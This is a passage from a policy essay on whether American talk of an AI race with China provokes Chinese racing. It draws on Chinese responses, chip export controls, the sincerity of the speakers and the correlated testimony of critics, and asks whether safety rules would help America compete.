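Whether the model fits AI depends on how China responds if it expects America to race. Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that Chinese leaders who believed the American warnings would logically try to catch up. If they thought they could not, they might try to stop everyone's progress, for example by seizing Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to the Cambridge anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) also fear that the idea of an arms race could be self-fulfilling. These are arguments about what Chinese leaders might do, made largely by Western writers.

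The evidence from China is more limited. Chinese officials and state media follow the American debate and use it to discredit American warnings. People's Daily Online used the paid influencer campaign this way, and China's commerce ministry used Amodei's call for a slowdown. Scholars such as Xue Lan and Sun Chenghao have made milder versions of the complaint. A Chinese reader who accepted these criticisms would have a reason to distrust even an accurate American warning about AI escaping control.

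The best direct evidence that American rhetoric weakens Chinese safety advocates is a single remark. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, when the White House released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting pointed to the plan's first line, which says America is in a race for "global dominance". The participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is plausible, because an adviser who proposes limits on Chinese companies can be accused of helping America win, just as Senator Sanders could be accused of helping China. But the remark reached the public second-hand, and a Chinese participant had some reason to blame Washington for Beijing's choices.

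The effect seems to have been limited. In the following fourteen months, Xi Jinping warned about losing control of AI, and China released the third version of its national safety framework. American talk of a race prevented neither, although Chinese rules might have gone further without it.

Repeated American claims that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI do not seem to have led it to adopt that goal so far. China's top economic planning body compared AI in *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which benefit a country that uses them widely, whoever invented them.

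The strongest sign of a spiral is in chips, where American actions probably mattered more than American words. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American technology controls and China's responses. Werner lists several measures China took after the controls began, including limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion fund for its domestic chip industry. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Such a warning makes it harder for the two countries' experts to learn how worried the other side is.

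China would have had reason to build its own chip industry after the 2022 export controls even if no American had called AI a race. But the rhetoric may have contributed by helping the controls win support in Washington. Chinese leaders also see American actions that contradict this rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, so it has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

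### Sincere speakers and real dangers

Many people who warn about China believe what they say. Werner finds that the early writings of Amodei and Altman show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest, though she suspects that investors and companies selling security services care mainly about profit. She herself thinks AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead. Rendall and colleagues also accept that some of the people giving these warnings are probably sincere.

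Sincerity rules out deliberate deception, but it doesn't make a report independent. If ten honest people learned from one another's essays that China is reckless, their claims still count as only one report, so the listener in the example should stay at 27 percent. Disclosing who pays a speaker helps against hired advocates, but with sincere ones it is more useful to ask how they know.

The danger may also be real. If the listener had started at 80 percent because of good evidence, caution would have failed the 75 percent test before anyone repeated the claim. If the rival in the example really is reckless, the listener who wrongly reached 94 percent makes the right choice by luck. Critics of the narrative therefore have to show both that people repeat it too often and that the evidence for Chinese recklessness is weak. Werner allows that companies might reasonably raise the alarm if Beijing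 were fully committed to AI while Washington lagged behind. In 2024 she thought Chinese models were about a year behind. By December 2026 the best Chinese open models trailed by about three months, so her condition is closer to being met on capability, if not on commitment to AGI.

The critics repeat one another too. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the "dangerous fiction" chapter and co-wrote both the 2018 paper and *When the Chips Are Down*. Transformer's article draws on his work, and Rendall and colleagues cite it. Counting these as separate findings that China is not racing would repeat the mistake of the listener who counted ten warnings. Safety groups gain influence and donations when people fear AI more than they fear China. Chinese state media have an even more obvious interest, because if American rhetoric drives China to race, Beijing is not to blame for racing.

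Some advocates of regulation accept the rivalry and argue that safety rules would help America win it. Werner thinks that securing model weights is the most important way to preserve the American lead, and notes that Meta's open releases gave Chinese developers a foundation to build on. Rules requiring companies to guard their weights would therefore slow China down and keep dangerous models away from criminals. Hyams thinks Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did, though Chan's testimony on distillation suggests that he overstates this. If either Werner or Hyams is right, caution puts America at less of a disadvantage against a reckless rival than opponents assume, and might even give it an advantage, as in the last row of the table.

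The argument that safety rules hold China back does not apply to a law that only requires American companies to publish safety plans, since that would do nothing to slow Chinese companies. The argument also keeps the debate centred on the rivalry. An American who supports safety rules because they hold China back has no reason to want China to adopt the same rules. A Chinese official who hears this argument has a new reason to suspect the next American proposal for joint limits.
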